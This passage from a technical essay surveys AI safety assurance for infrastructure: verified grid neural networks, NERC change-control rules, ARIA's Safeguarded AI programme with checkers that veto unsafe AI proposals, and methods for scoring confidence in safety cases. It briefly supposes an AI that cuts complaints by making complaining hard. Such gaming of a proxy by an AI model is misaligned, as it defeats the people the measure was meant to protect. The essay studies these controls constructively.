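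Filtering reduces the time that the network saves. On this grid, the network and the calculation together take 1/130 of the solver's time. If the filter rejects 5% of proposals and the solver handles those, the average time rises to about 1/17 of the solver's (1/130 + 0.05). A full N-1 check also needs a calculation for the loss of each of about 400 lines. Without shortcuts, these calculations would take three times as long as the original optimisation, although a conventional solver that enforces N-1 also does extra work.

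A certificate can greatly reduce the computation needed for checking. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies* applies this idea to cost. In the city example, buying everything locally costs £5,000 an hour, and each megawatt from the distant generator saves £30. The line carries at most 80 MW, so no safe choice can cost less than £5,000 − £2,400 = £2,600. If a network proposes taking 78 MW from the distant generator and 22 MW locally, at £2,660, this calculation proves that the proposal is within 2.3% of the lowest possible cost, without the problem having to be solved again.

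The guarantees depend on different assumptions, including the grid's topology, meaning which lines and switches connect which buses:

| Guarantee | Grid model | Demand | Topology | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Venzke and colleagues) | Linear, with constant voltages | Each load at 60–100% of its maximum | Fixed | Voltages drop, or a line fails and changes the flows |
| Upper bound (Giraud and colleagues) | Full AC equations for a steady state | Each load at 60–100% of its maximum | Fixed | The bound is too high to be useful, or a generator cannot change its output quickly enough |
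| Filter | The operator's own model | Current measurements or a forecast | As the control system records it | A measurement or a recorded switch position is wrong |

Neither proof covers N-1. For the 118-bus grid, researchers could repeat the line calculation with each of the 186 lines removed one at a time, which would take about four hours at the average speed Venzke and colleagues report. If a permanent change to the grid requires a new neural network, the delay is longer. Training the voltage network for the 793-bus grid took 28 hours.

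A filter adapts to such changes immediately, but only if its model is up to date. During the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, a regional coordinator's grid model was not working for much of the afternoon. The problem began with an incorrect line status in the model. A learned controller using the same data would probably have been wrong too, and a filter based on that model could not have caught the mistake.

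### What operators use in 2026

Grid operators mostly describe using AI for forecasts and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, covers better forecasts and tools that give control-room staff real-time recommendations. PJM (2024), the largest grid operator in the United States, concluded from its own trials that AI has enormous potential but that realising it will take time. The US Energy Department is funding further tools for grid operations and real-time support, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

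Even an error in a demand forecast can leave a grid in breach of the N-1 criterion, which requires it to withstand the loss of any single component. Suppose an operator keeps 1,000 MW in reserve, enough to replace its largest generator. If the forecast is 600 MW too low, meeting the extra demand leaves only 400 MW in reserve, and losing that generator would leave the grid 600 MW short.

Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) reports that uneven results and a lack of records hold back wider use of AI at utilities. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility would struggle to investigate a bad recommendation, let alone estimate how often the system makes one.

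The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Energy Department after the October 2023 executive order on AI, focus on how AI could support reliability while the grid is changing rapidly. A utility cannot work out from a list of benefits how accurate a network has to be, or what to check when a supplier changes it. The NERC rules closest to covering supplier changes are about cyber security.

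### Whether change control catches a new model

CIP-010 is NERC's standard for controlling changes to the computer systems that run the high-voltage grid. It applies to systems whose compromise would have a high or medium impact. The current version, CIP-010-4, relies on a baseline, a record of each system's configuration. After a change, the utility must confirm that its security controls still work and update the baseline within 30 days, according to Texas RE's *Vulnerability and Configuration Management*. For some changes, it must also verify who supplied the software and that nobody has tampered with it (Ferris, *CIP-010-4 R1*, 2025).

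The next version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, takes effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). It is one of 11 standards that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved in March 2026, mainly to accommodate virtual machines. It replaces rules built around a baseline with a requirement that the utility authorise any change that alters the behaviour of cyber security controls, such as password systems or protection against malicious code. For high-impact systems, the utility must also test these changes before using them and check for unauthorised ones at least once every 35 days. The monitoring rule applies only "per system capability". FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains the commission's concern that utilities could decide for themselves when this exception applies.

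If a supplier's update installs new software on one of these systems, the utility will probably notice it, but the required tests cover security, not the quality of the model's advice. An update that made a model recommend a dangerous action in one case in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000 would still pass if the passwords, logs and network connections worked as before. The requirements also do not mention AI models, so it is unclear whether a file of new weights counts as software.

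If the model runs on the supplier's servers and the utility receives only recommendations, the supplier can replace the model without installing anything at the utility, and CIP-010 would probably not apply to the change. CIP-010 also does not cover a forecasting tool on an office computer outside the high- and medium-impact systems, even if control-room staff rely on its results.

A utility could run its own tests on each new version. By the rule for failure-free tests, replaying 3,000 representative past cases would give a 95% chance of exposing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, provided someone can recognise the bad advice. For a network like those of Venzke and colleagues, the utility could also recalculate the worst case, which took them about five minutes on a laptop. The utility would need advance notice of the update to replay the cases, and the network's weights to recalculate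 the worst case. CIP-010-5 does not oblige suppliers to provide either, and it explicitly excludes contract terms and vendor performance from its rules on verifying software.

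## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and proof against a model of the world

The proofs about grid networks apply only to the equations and the range of demand that the researchers chose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of conditional proof as the basis for trusting AI in general, including future systems more capable than people. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme to put the idea into practice. The programme has since shifted its focus from controlling infrastructure to cybersecurity, and its most detailed grid result is a simulation without a safety guarantee.

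### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable and how unlikely the others must be. The verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that holds if the world model is right.

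The ACAS Xu networks show why the world model matters. Katz and colleagues needed no model of flight to prove that a network gives certain advice in certain positions. Bak and Tran had to add equations of motion to find out whether the aircraft would collide.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | The top level |
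|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 9: a proven upper limit on the failure probability | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

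"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above, but different parts of a system's world model can be at different levels. For example, a water company's model of a pressure sensor could be much stronger than its model of how customers respond to a drought warning.

### A certificate for a random system

Many real systems are random, so the verifier has to bound the probability of failure instead of proving that nothing ever goes wrong. A certificate can establish this bound with little calculation.

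Suppose a neural network sets the speed of a drainage pump in a pump hall flooded with 20 cm of storm water. In the world model, the water falls by 10 cm each minute with probability 0.8 and rises by 10 cm with probability 0.2. The water ruins the motor if it reaches 50 cm, and the episode ends when the hall is dry. The specification allows at most a 2% chance of ruining the motor.

The certificate is a function $V$ that gives every water level a number and meets three conditions:

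- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at least 1 at every unsafe level.
- From any safe level, the expected value of $V$ a minute later is no higher than its value now.

For this pump, $V = 4^{(x-50)/10}$ works, where $x$ is the depth in centimetres:

| Depth | $V$ now | Expected $V$ a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1/1024 | 1/1024 (the episode is over) |
| 10 cm | 1/256 | 0.8 × 1/1024 + 0.2 × 1/64 = 1/256 |
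| 20 cm | 1/64 | 0.8 × 1/256 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 1/64 |
| 30 cm | 1/16 | 0.8 × 1/64 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| 40 cm | 1/4 | 0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2 × 1 = 1/4 |
| 50 cm | 1 | Unsafe |

The chance that the water ever reaches 50 cm is at most the value of $V$ at the start, which is 1/64, or about 1.6%. To see why, stop the clock if the water reaches 50 cm. By the third condition, the expected value of $V$ at any later time $t$ is still at most 1/64. But $V$ is at least 1 in every case where the motor is ruined, and it is never negative in the others, so

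$$P(\text{ruined by time } t) \le E[V_t] \le V_{\text{start}} = \tfrac{1}{64}.$$

This holds for every $t$. The exact probability is 15/1023, or about 1.5%, so the certificate's bound is very close to the exact value here. Mathematicians call a function that satisfies the third condition a supermartingale.

Most infrastructure never reaches a point where the episode is over. If storms keep coming for ever, the motor will almost certainly flood one day, and no certificate can prove otherwise. Engineers can instead let the expected value of $V$ rise by a small amount $c$ at each step. The same argument then gives

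$$P(\text{unsafe within } N \text{ steps}) \le V_{\text{start}} + cN.$$

With hourly steps, $c = 10^{-8}$ and $V_{\text{start}} = 10^{-5}$, the chance of an unsafe state within a year is at most about $10^{-4}$. In this form, $c$ is close to the hazard rate that a railway or an IEC 61508 safety case needs.

### Training a certificate and checking it

Nobody can write $V$ by hand for a system with hundreds of interacting quantities, so researchers train a second neural network to calculate it. The training software picks random states and penalises the network wherever one of the three conditions fails. After enough training, the network usually satisfies all three on the states used in training.

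That isn't yet a proof, because the conditions have to hold everywhere. To check that they do, a separate checker can use solvers like those for the ACAS Xu networks, or test a fine grid of points with a safety margin. For example, suppose the water can have any depth, the checker tests every whole centimetre, and the expected change in $V$ varies by at most 0.002 per centimetre of depth. Every depth is within half a centimetre of a tested point, so the expected change there differs by at most 0.001 from the change at that point. If $V$ is expected to fall by at least 0.001 at every tested point, it cannot be expected to rise anywhere in between. If the checker finds a state that breaks a condition, the software adds it to the training data and tries again.

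The main attraction of this division of labour is that people need to trust only the checker, which can be small, even if they don't understand the trained network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann wants ARIA's tools to store certificates alongside the world models they apply to, and to feed failed checks back into the search. ARIA also funds a project by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about order and timing, for example that voltage always recovers after a fault.

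However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of quantities. At 100 values per quantity, one quantity needs 100 points and ten need 10²⁰. Solvers can handle large regions at once, but they also slow down as systems grow.

### From a gatekeeper for the grid to cybersecurity

ARIA's original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits. One of the first examples was balancing the electricity grid. Balancing cost £7 billion in Britain in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so a 1% saving would be £70 million a year, more than the whole programme costs.

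The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its main strands have had very different fates:

| Strand | Funding announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of models and specifications | £3.5 million in the first call | ARIA funded 22 projects |
| Software tools and interfaces | £14.2 million | ARIA expanded the work |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
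| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million | Nine teams took part |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | ARIA dropped it |
| Cybersecurity | £22 million | ARIA funded eight projects |

The machine-learning strand was supposed to train AI to write world models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. Commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of these abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which any capable model could use.

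Dropping the second phase of applications matters more for infrastructure, because that phase was a call for AI that controls physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the decision to rapid AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk models from the public. A demonstration of safer deployment would do less good if anyone could use a dangerous model without the safeguards. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

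Cybersecurity is the first priority in the new thesis. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. Proofs have worked in cybersecurity before. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified software that included the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

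A verified firewall would protect a grid controller from intruders but not from its own mistakes. If the controller sends a dangerous command with the correct password, the firewall should let it through. Ammann still lists energy and transport among later applications and leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027.

### What the application teams produced

Two of the nine teams in the first phase were from Oxford, according to the university's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One set out to calculate failure probabilities for AI that manages business processes. The other, SAGEflex, worked on coordinating millions of batteries, heat pumps and electric cars, and has published the most detailed results.

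In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test model of a local grid. Each home had solar panels and one controllable device, which was a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. Each device had its own neural network with just 16 hidden units, which took eight local quantities as inputs, such as the electricity price and the voltage at the house. The devices did not communicate with each other.

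During training, the software used the full AC power-flow equations to work out how each device affected the voltages, and penalised any that left the permitted range. Training all 1,000 networks took 15 minutes on one workstation. These are the results for one test day:

| | Trained without the voltage penalty | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest voltage (normal = 1, limit = 1.05) | 1.0862 | 1.0595 |
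| Excess over the limit | 0.0362 | 0.0095 |
| Cost for all homes | $4,452 | $4,724 |

The penalty removed about three-quarters of the excess and raised the cost by 6%. Over 31 test days in January, the method cost about 12% less than a simple baseline with idle batteries and generators at full power. It was also the cheapest of the learning methods that Zhou and colleagues compared.

This is a good engineering result, but it has only two of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI. The power-flow equations are a world model and the voltage limits are a specification, but a training penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. Because the simulated voltage exceeded 1.05 on the test day, no valid certificate can prove that these networks always keep it within that limit. The researchers would have to loosen the limit, retrain the networks, or block unsafe actions before the devices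 carry them out.

PSAL Oxford's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists three objectives, one of which is to extend the team's software to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. The page lists two outputs, the simulation and a study of AI data centres that reduce their power use to help steady the grid's frequency.

Another team, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, then built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes. ARIA reports that it is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. A world model can take a lot of work before anyone tries to prove anything about it, as the number of interviews suggests.

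### If the model is wrong

The most obvious objection to this kind of proof is that the real world may not behave like the model. Suppose the water in the pump hall actually rises with probability 0.3 instead of the model's 0.2. The chance of ruining the motor is then about 6.5%, four times the certified limit, even though every step of the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer first that the model should include its own uncertainty. The engineers could state only that the probability of a rise is at most 0.3. They would then need a certificate that works for every value up to 0.3, such as $V = (7/3)^{(x-50)/10}$. This gives a valid limit of 7.9%, but it is five times weaker and no longer shows that the pump meets its 2% specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, by listing everything a person might do and proving safety in each case. If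 the list includes an operator who switches off the pump during a storm, there may be no such proof.

Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to include. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to allow for them by assuming that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A property proved for $n$ steps then holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. SAGEflex uses 15-minute steps, or about 35,000 a year. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the proof could fail to apply in about 3.4% of years.

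Supporting $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ at 95% confidence would take three million steps in which the model matched reality, or about 86 years on one local grid. The proof therefore moves the need for long testing from the controller to the model. This is still an improvement, because a hundred similar grids could collect the data in under a year, and engineers could reuse much of it after retraining the controller, whereas Waymo's miles lose some of their value with every software update. Reuse is limited because a new controller may push the grid into conditions where nobody has compared the model with reality.

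Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. That may be true of a superintelligent system, but a grid controller can cause a blackout without planning one. In August 2003, a single incorrect line status disabled a regional coordinator's model.

They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is correct, but some methods need fewer assumptions. The 1,500 tests of the pump trip required a realistic mix of demands but no equations for how water behaves.

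### Defining harm, and deciding how much to accept

Many harms are harder to define than a motor under water. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but an AI that tries hard to reduce complaints may do so by making it difficult to complain.

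They reply that most other approaches to AI safety face the same problem, and that AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each component. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear, even though nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like. This last reply is strongest for infrastructure, where operators already have limits on voltage, pressure and distance between trains.

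Even a precise limit involves choosing who bears the risk and the cost. In the SAGEflex simulation, keeping the voltage down cost an extra $272 on the test day, partly because some homes had to reduce their generators' output. Zhou and colleagues left out the question of how to share profits fairly. A specification that covers only voltage and total cost could therefore let the software restrict the same few homes every day, and the proof that it meets the specification would still be valid.

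Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk. Ammann's thesis includes research on how to do this, using methods such as public deliberation and mathematical bargaining rules. The choice of rule can greatly affect the result. Suppose people living near the pump station would accept one burst main in 1,000 years, while those who mainly want lower bills would accept one in 100. Averaging the two yearly rates gives one burst in 182 years, but averaging the orders of magnitude gives one in 316. Someone with the authority to choose between these results has to do so, because mathematics doesn't favor either.

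Ammann also suggests limiting harm relative to doing nothing. If a town has a 5% chance of a blackout each year without the AI, a specification might allow the AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points. The existing risk from storms would then not count against the AI. But doing nothing can be a very low standard on a grid that needs constant control, so the regulator would have to choose the baseline as carefully as the limit.

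### Networks too large to analyse

General-purpose language models are far larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition. Proving anything useful about all their possible outputs looks hopeless with current methods.

Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid the problem by checking outputs instead. For example, if a language model translates a program from one programming language to another, the verifier only has to show that the two programs do the same thing, which doesn't require understanding the language model.

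A certificate can extend this to an AI that acts repeatedly. Suppose the water in the pump hall is 30 cm deep, where $V$ is 1/16, or 0.0625. A large model proposes a slower pump speed that would raise the chance of rising water to 0.3. The expected value of $V$ would then be

$$0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{64} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.086,$$

which is higher than 0.0625, so the checker refuses. As long as some permitted speed always exists and the pump falls back to it, the 1.6% limit holds whatever the large model proposes. This works for pump speeds, switching plans and computer code, because the world model can predict what each of them does. It doesn't work for a paragraph of advice to an operator unless the model also covers how the operator will respond.

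### Whether specifications are now harder than proofs

Proofs about software used to take a lot of work. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that the proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, the 100,000 lines in Sizewell B's protection system would have taken about 230 person-years.

In 2026, AI agents produced some very large computer-checked proofs within weeks. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple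 groups. The human-written proof fills about 15,000 pages.

If agents can prove properties of safety-critical systems as quickly, the hard part of a safety case should now be writing the model and the specification. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these, and wants tools that help people find mistakes in them. A proof checker cannot find such mistakes. Suppose an agent has to write a firewall and prove that no unauthorised message gets through. A firewall that blocks every message meets this specification, but it would also block an engineer's urgent command to open a circuit breaker. The checker would still accept the proof, because the mistake is in the specification.

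The mathematical results support the claim less directly than they seem to. Mathematicians had already published proofs of both theorems, so the projects show how quickly agents can make a known proof checkable. They involved no world model, and there was little doubt about the specification because everyone agreed on what the theorems stated.

Power grids are a counterexample. The voltage limits and the AC power-flow equations are decades old, so Giraud and colleagues had a model and a specification before they started. They still could not prove a useful voltage limit for their largest network, partly because the tool ran out of time and perhaps also because the network really does break the limits. Faster proofs would help only with the first problem.

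The claim therefore looks right for conventional software, where AI can write the program and prove it correct, but it is doubtful for neural networks that control physical systems, at least where engineers already agree on the equations and the limits.

ARIA's cybersecurity projects should provide better evidence about software. ARIA requires teams in its current call to state their assumptions about attackers, and a separate team will try to break each verified system. If that team succeeds mostly in ways the assumptions left out, such as stealing a password, specifications are the weak point. If the project teams keep ending their eight-week work cycles with unfinished proofs, finding proofs is still the bottleneck.

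## Attempts to compute confidence in a whole safety argument

A proof or a run of tests supports one claim in a safety case, but a regulator has to decide whether to believe the top-level claim. In the pump station case, that decision depends on the hazard study, maintenance records, trip tests and failure analysis together. Conservative Bayesian inference, which gave a minimum confidence that Waymo's death rate was below a limit, handles one claim at a time. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to combine confidence in all the parts of an argument into a single figure.

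The figure matters because a mistaken argument adds to the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this, where $P_{ok}$ is the confidence that the argument is correct:

$$R = P_{ok}R_{ok} + (1-P_{ok})R_{\neg ok}.$$

Suppose the water company is 90% confident in its argument that the trip fails on one demand in 500, and thinks the trip could fail on one demand in ten if the argument is wrong. The overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0118. With a valve fault every two years, the company should expect a burst main about once in 170 years instead of once in 1,000. Most of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong.

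### Ten premises at 95%

Suppose a claim is true only if ten premises are all true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, confidence in the claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the assessor knows nothing about how the premises depend on each other, the safe method is to add up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%, so the assessor can be sure only that confidence in the claim is at least 50%.

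Confidence is that low only if no two premises are ever false together, so that each one removes a separate 5%. If all ten are false in exactly the same circumstances, confidence is 95%. A partly shared cause gives something in between. For example, suppose all ten premises rely on one drawing of the plant, which has a 2.5% chance of being so wrong that they are all false. If the remaining doubts are independent, confidence in the claim is

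$$0.975 \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.975}\right)^{10} \approx 0.75.$$

A shared cause of error helps here because the errors fall in the same cases, but it hurts when the premises are alternative reasons to believe the same claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. A 2% chance that the testers and the analysts both examined the wrong version of the program raises the doubt to about 2.2%.

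Bloomfield and Rushby list several formulas and apply them to the same three premises, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the premises support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
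| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

(In the third calculation, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the later premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.) The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the experts' estimates, so a safety case that reports a confidence figure needs to justify that choice.

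### Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and Certus

*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares three methods. To see how they differ, suppose the claim about the pump trip rests on the premises that the tests were realistic (90% confidence) and that the test equipment detected every failure (80% confidence).

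In the Bayesian network method, every claim has a probability, and the assessor describes how each claim depends on its premises. One parameter is how far belief in the claim falls if a particular premise is false. Another is how much doubt remains if all the premises are true. Suppose unrealistic tests would destroy the case for the trip, faulty equipment would halve belief in it, and 2% doubt would remain in any event. Confidence in the trip is then

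$$0.98 \times 0.9 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5) \approx 0.79.$$

Dempster-Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The assessor might divide opinion on the realism of the tests into 0.90 for, 0.02 against and 0.08 undecided, and opinion on the equipment into 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. In a simple version where both premises must be true and are independent, belief in the trip is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. If all the undecided opinion moved to "for", belief would be 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93. More evidence would narrow this range of 72% to 93%. The version that Diemert and Weber analyse uses five-point scales and needs extra parameters for what each premise implies when it is true and when it is false.

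Diemert and Weber (2025) designed Certus, a small programming language that expresses confidence in words instead of probabilities. They define "high" confidence as a fuzzy set that fully includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. The assessor writes a rule for each step of the argument, such as "the claim is only as strong as its weakest premise". If there is very high confidence that the tests were realistic and high confidence that the equipment worked, this rule gives high confidence in the trip.

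Diemert and Weber chose to express confidence in words partly because people misread numbers. A manager might take 0.93 confidence in a safety claim to mean a 7% chance that the system fails. Verbal ratings prevent that mistake, but the company still has to decide whether "high" confidence is enough to start the pump.

### How much work the methods take

A real argument has hundreds of claims and pieces of evidence. Diemert and Weber took the average size of six published assurance cases and modelled an argument of about 350 elements, counting every decision that an assessor would have to make:

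| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

In the worst case, the assessor sets every parameter by hand. Certus has nine levels of belief and would need a separate rule for every combination of levels across a claim's premises, or 729 rules for a claim with three premises. The average case assumes that software supplies sensible defaults for four out of five steps.

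The hours are much less certain than the counts. Diemert and Weber say they chose the times by intuition, assuming five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for each decision about a step in the argument. The judgements about evidence account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus and 22 of the 26 for Dempster-Shafer, which requires two judgements per item of evidence. If an assessor could make both in five minutes, Dempster-Shafer would take about 15 hours, and all three methods would take similar amounts of time. If each judgement took an hour, as it might for a long test report, Certus and the Bayesian network would each take about 135 hours. That much work may be justified for a reactor if the result is trustworthy.

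### A failed proof that hardly changes the result

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report that became a journal article in 2017, Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that such methods give trustworthy results. They reviewed twelve methods and showed by example that nine could give implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example. The last was the Bayesian network method in Diemert and Weber's comparison. Graydon and Holloway could not tell exactly what the claims in its published example meant, so the lack of an implausible result is not evidence that the method works.

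One of their counterexamples concerns a Dempster-Shafer method and a system with 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs show that the design eliminates the first 20, and the assessor gives each proof a support of 0.8. For the last hazard there is a fault tree analysis (0.7 for, 0.1 against, 0.2 undecided) and a set of tests (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Dempster's rule combines these by adding up the pairs of opinions that favour the claim, then rescaling to leave out the pairs that contradict each other:

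$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{1 - (0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5)} \approx 0.815.$$

The method then averages over the hazards to find the support for the top claim, that the engineers have dealt with all of them:

$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 0.815}{21} \approx 0.801.$$

Now suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that proof shows nothing, and its support drops to 0.05. The average becomes

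$$\frac{19 \times 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815}{21} \approx 0.765.$$

The method still accepts the argument because support far exceeds the remaining uncertainty of 0.096. But there is no longer any good evidence that the system is safe from hazard 20, and the top claim is that it is safe from all 21 hazards.

The result also depends on how the analysts count hazards. If they describe the first 19 as a single hazard, the same evidence gives (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3, or 0.555, although nothing about the system has changed. (Graydon and Holloway print 0.079 because they divided by 21 instead of 3.)

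A Bayesian method had a different fault, in that it gave too little weight to whether the hazard list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An assessor who was almost sure that the list was incomplete would be unlikely to be that confident in the system's safety.

They found only one experiment that compared a method's results with people's judgements. In it, 31 master's students assessed steps in arguments on a verbal scale. The method's results differed from the students' answers by about one category, roughly as much as the students' own answers varied when they repeated an assessment. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters.

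Many engineers also distrust these methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

### Assurance 2.0 puts defeaters before numbers

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, makes the numbers secondary. The assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that each claim really follows from the ones below it and that the evidence is strong enough to treat as true. They then look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds, which in the pump case might be:

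- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, for example a report that an identical trip failed twice in 100 demands at another station.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example a discovery that someone filled in part of the test log from memory.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the link between them, for example the fact that engineers replaced the trip's pressure sensor after the tests.

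The company has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Small doubts can add up, so ten minor warnings from a static analysis tool may be acceptable when a hundred are not. The aim is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision. The assessors calculate confidence only after the argument meets this standard, mainly to compare versions of the argument and find its weakest parts.

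Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect this approach. In the failed proof example, an assessor who knew the premises were wrong would reject the claim about hazard 20 before calculating anything. That is the right outcome, but it comes from the search for defeaters, not the confidence figure. If nobody notices the mistake, the proof keeps its support of 0.8 under any formula.

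They handle the hazard list example better, because they multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, overall confidence is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

Averaging can still hide a weak premise. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three situations account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence that the system handles them is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a reasonable figure for confidence that the system will handle whichever situation comes up next. But confidence that it handles all three cannot exceed the 80% for the weakest, and is only 68% if the three are independent. Weighting by risk does solve the problem of counting hazards, because splitting one hazard into ten parts also splits its weight.

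Calculating probabilities can still reveal a weakness that a logical check would miss. Bloomfield and Rushby use a small Bayesian network to model a program that has passed its tests, with probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air". Passing the tests raises confidence that the program is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%, but an incorrect program would also pass 33% of the time because the test oracle is often wrong. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test, that 33% falls to 13%, an improvement they could not have identified from the 99.5% alone.

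Bloomfield and Rushby support their approach with worked examples like these, but not with an experiment on whether it helps assessors make better decisions. The approach's success also depends on who looks for the defeaters. A company that wants to open its plant has little reason to search hard for them, so Barrett and colleagues recommend including outsiders.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

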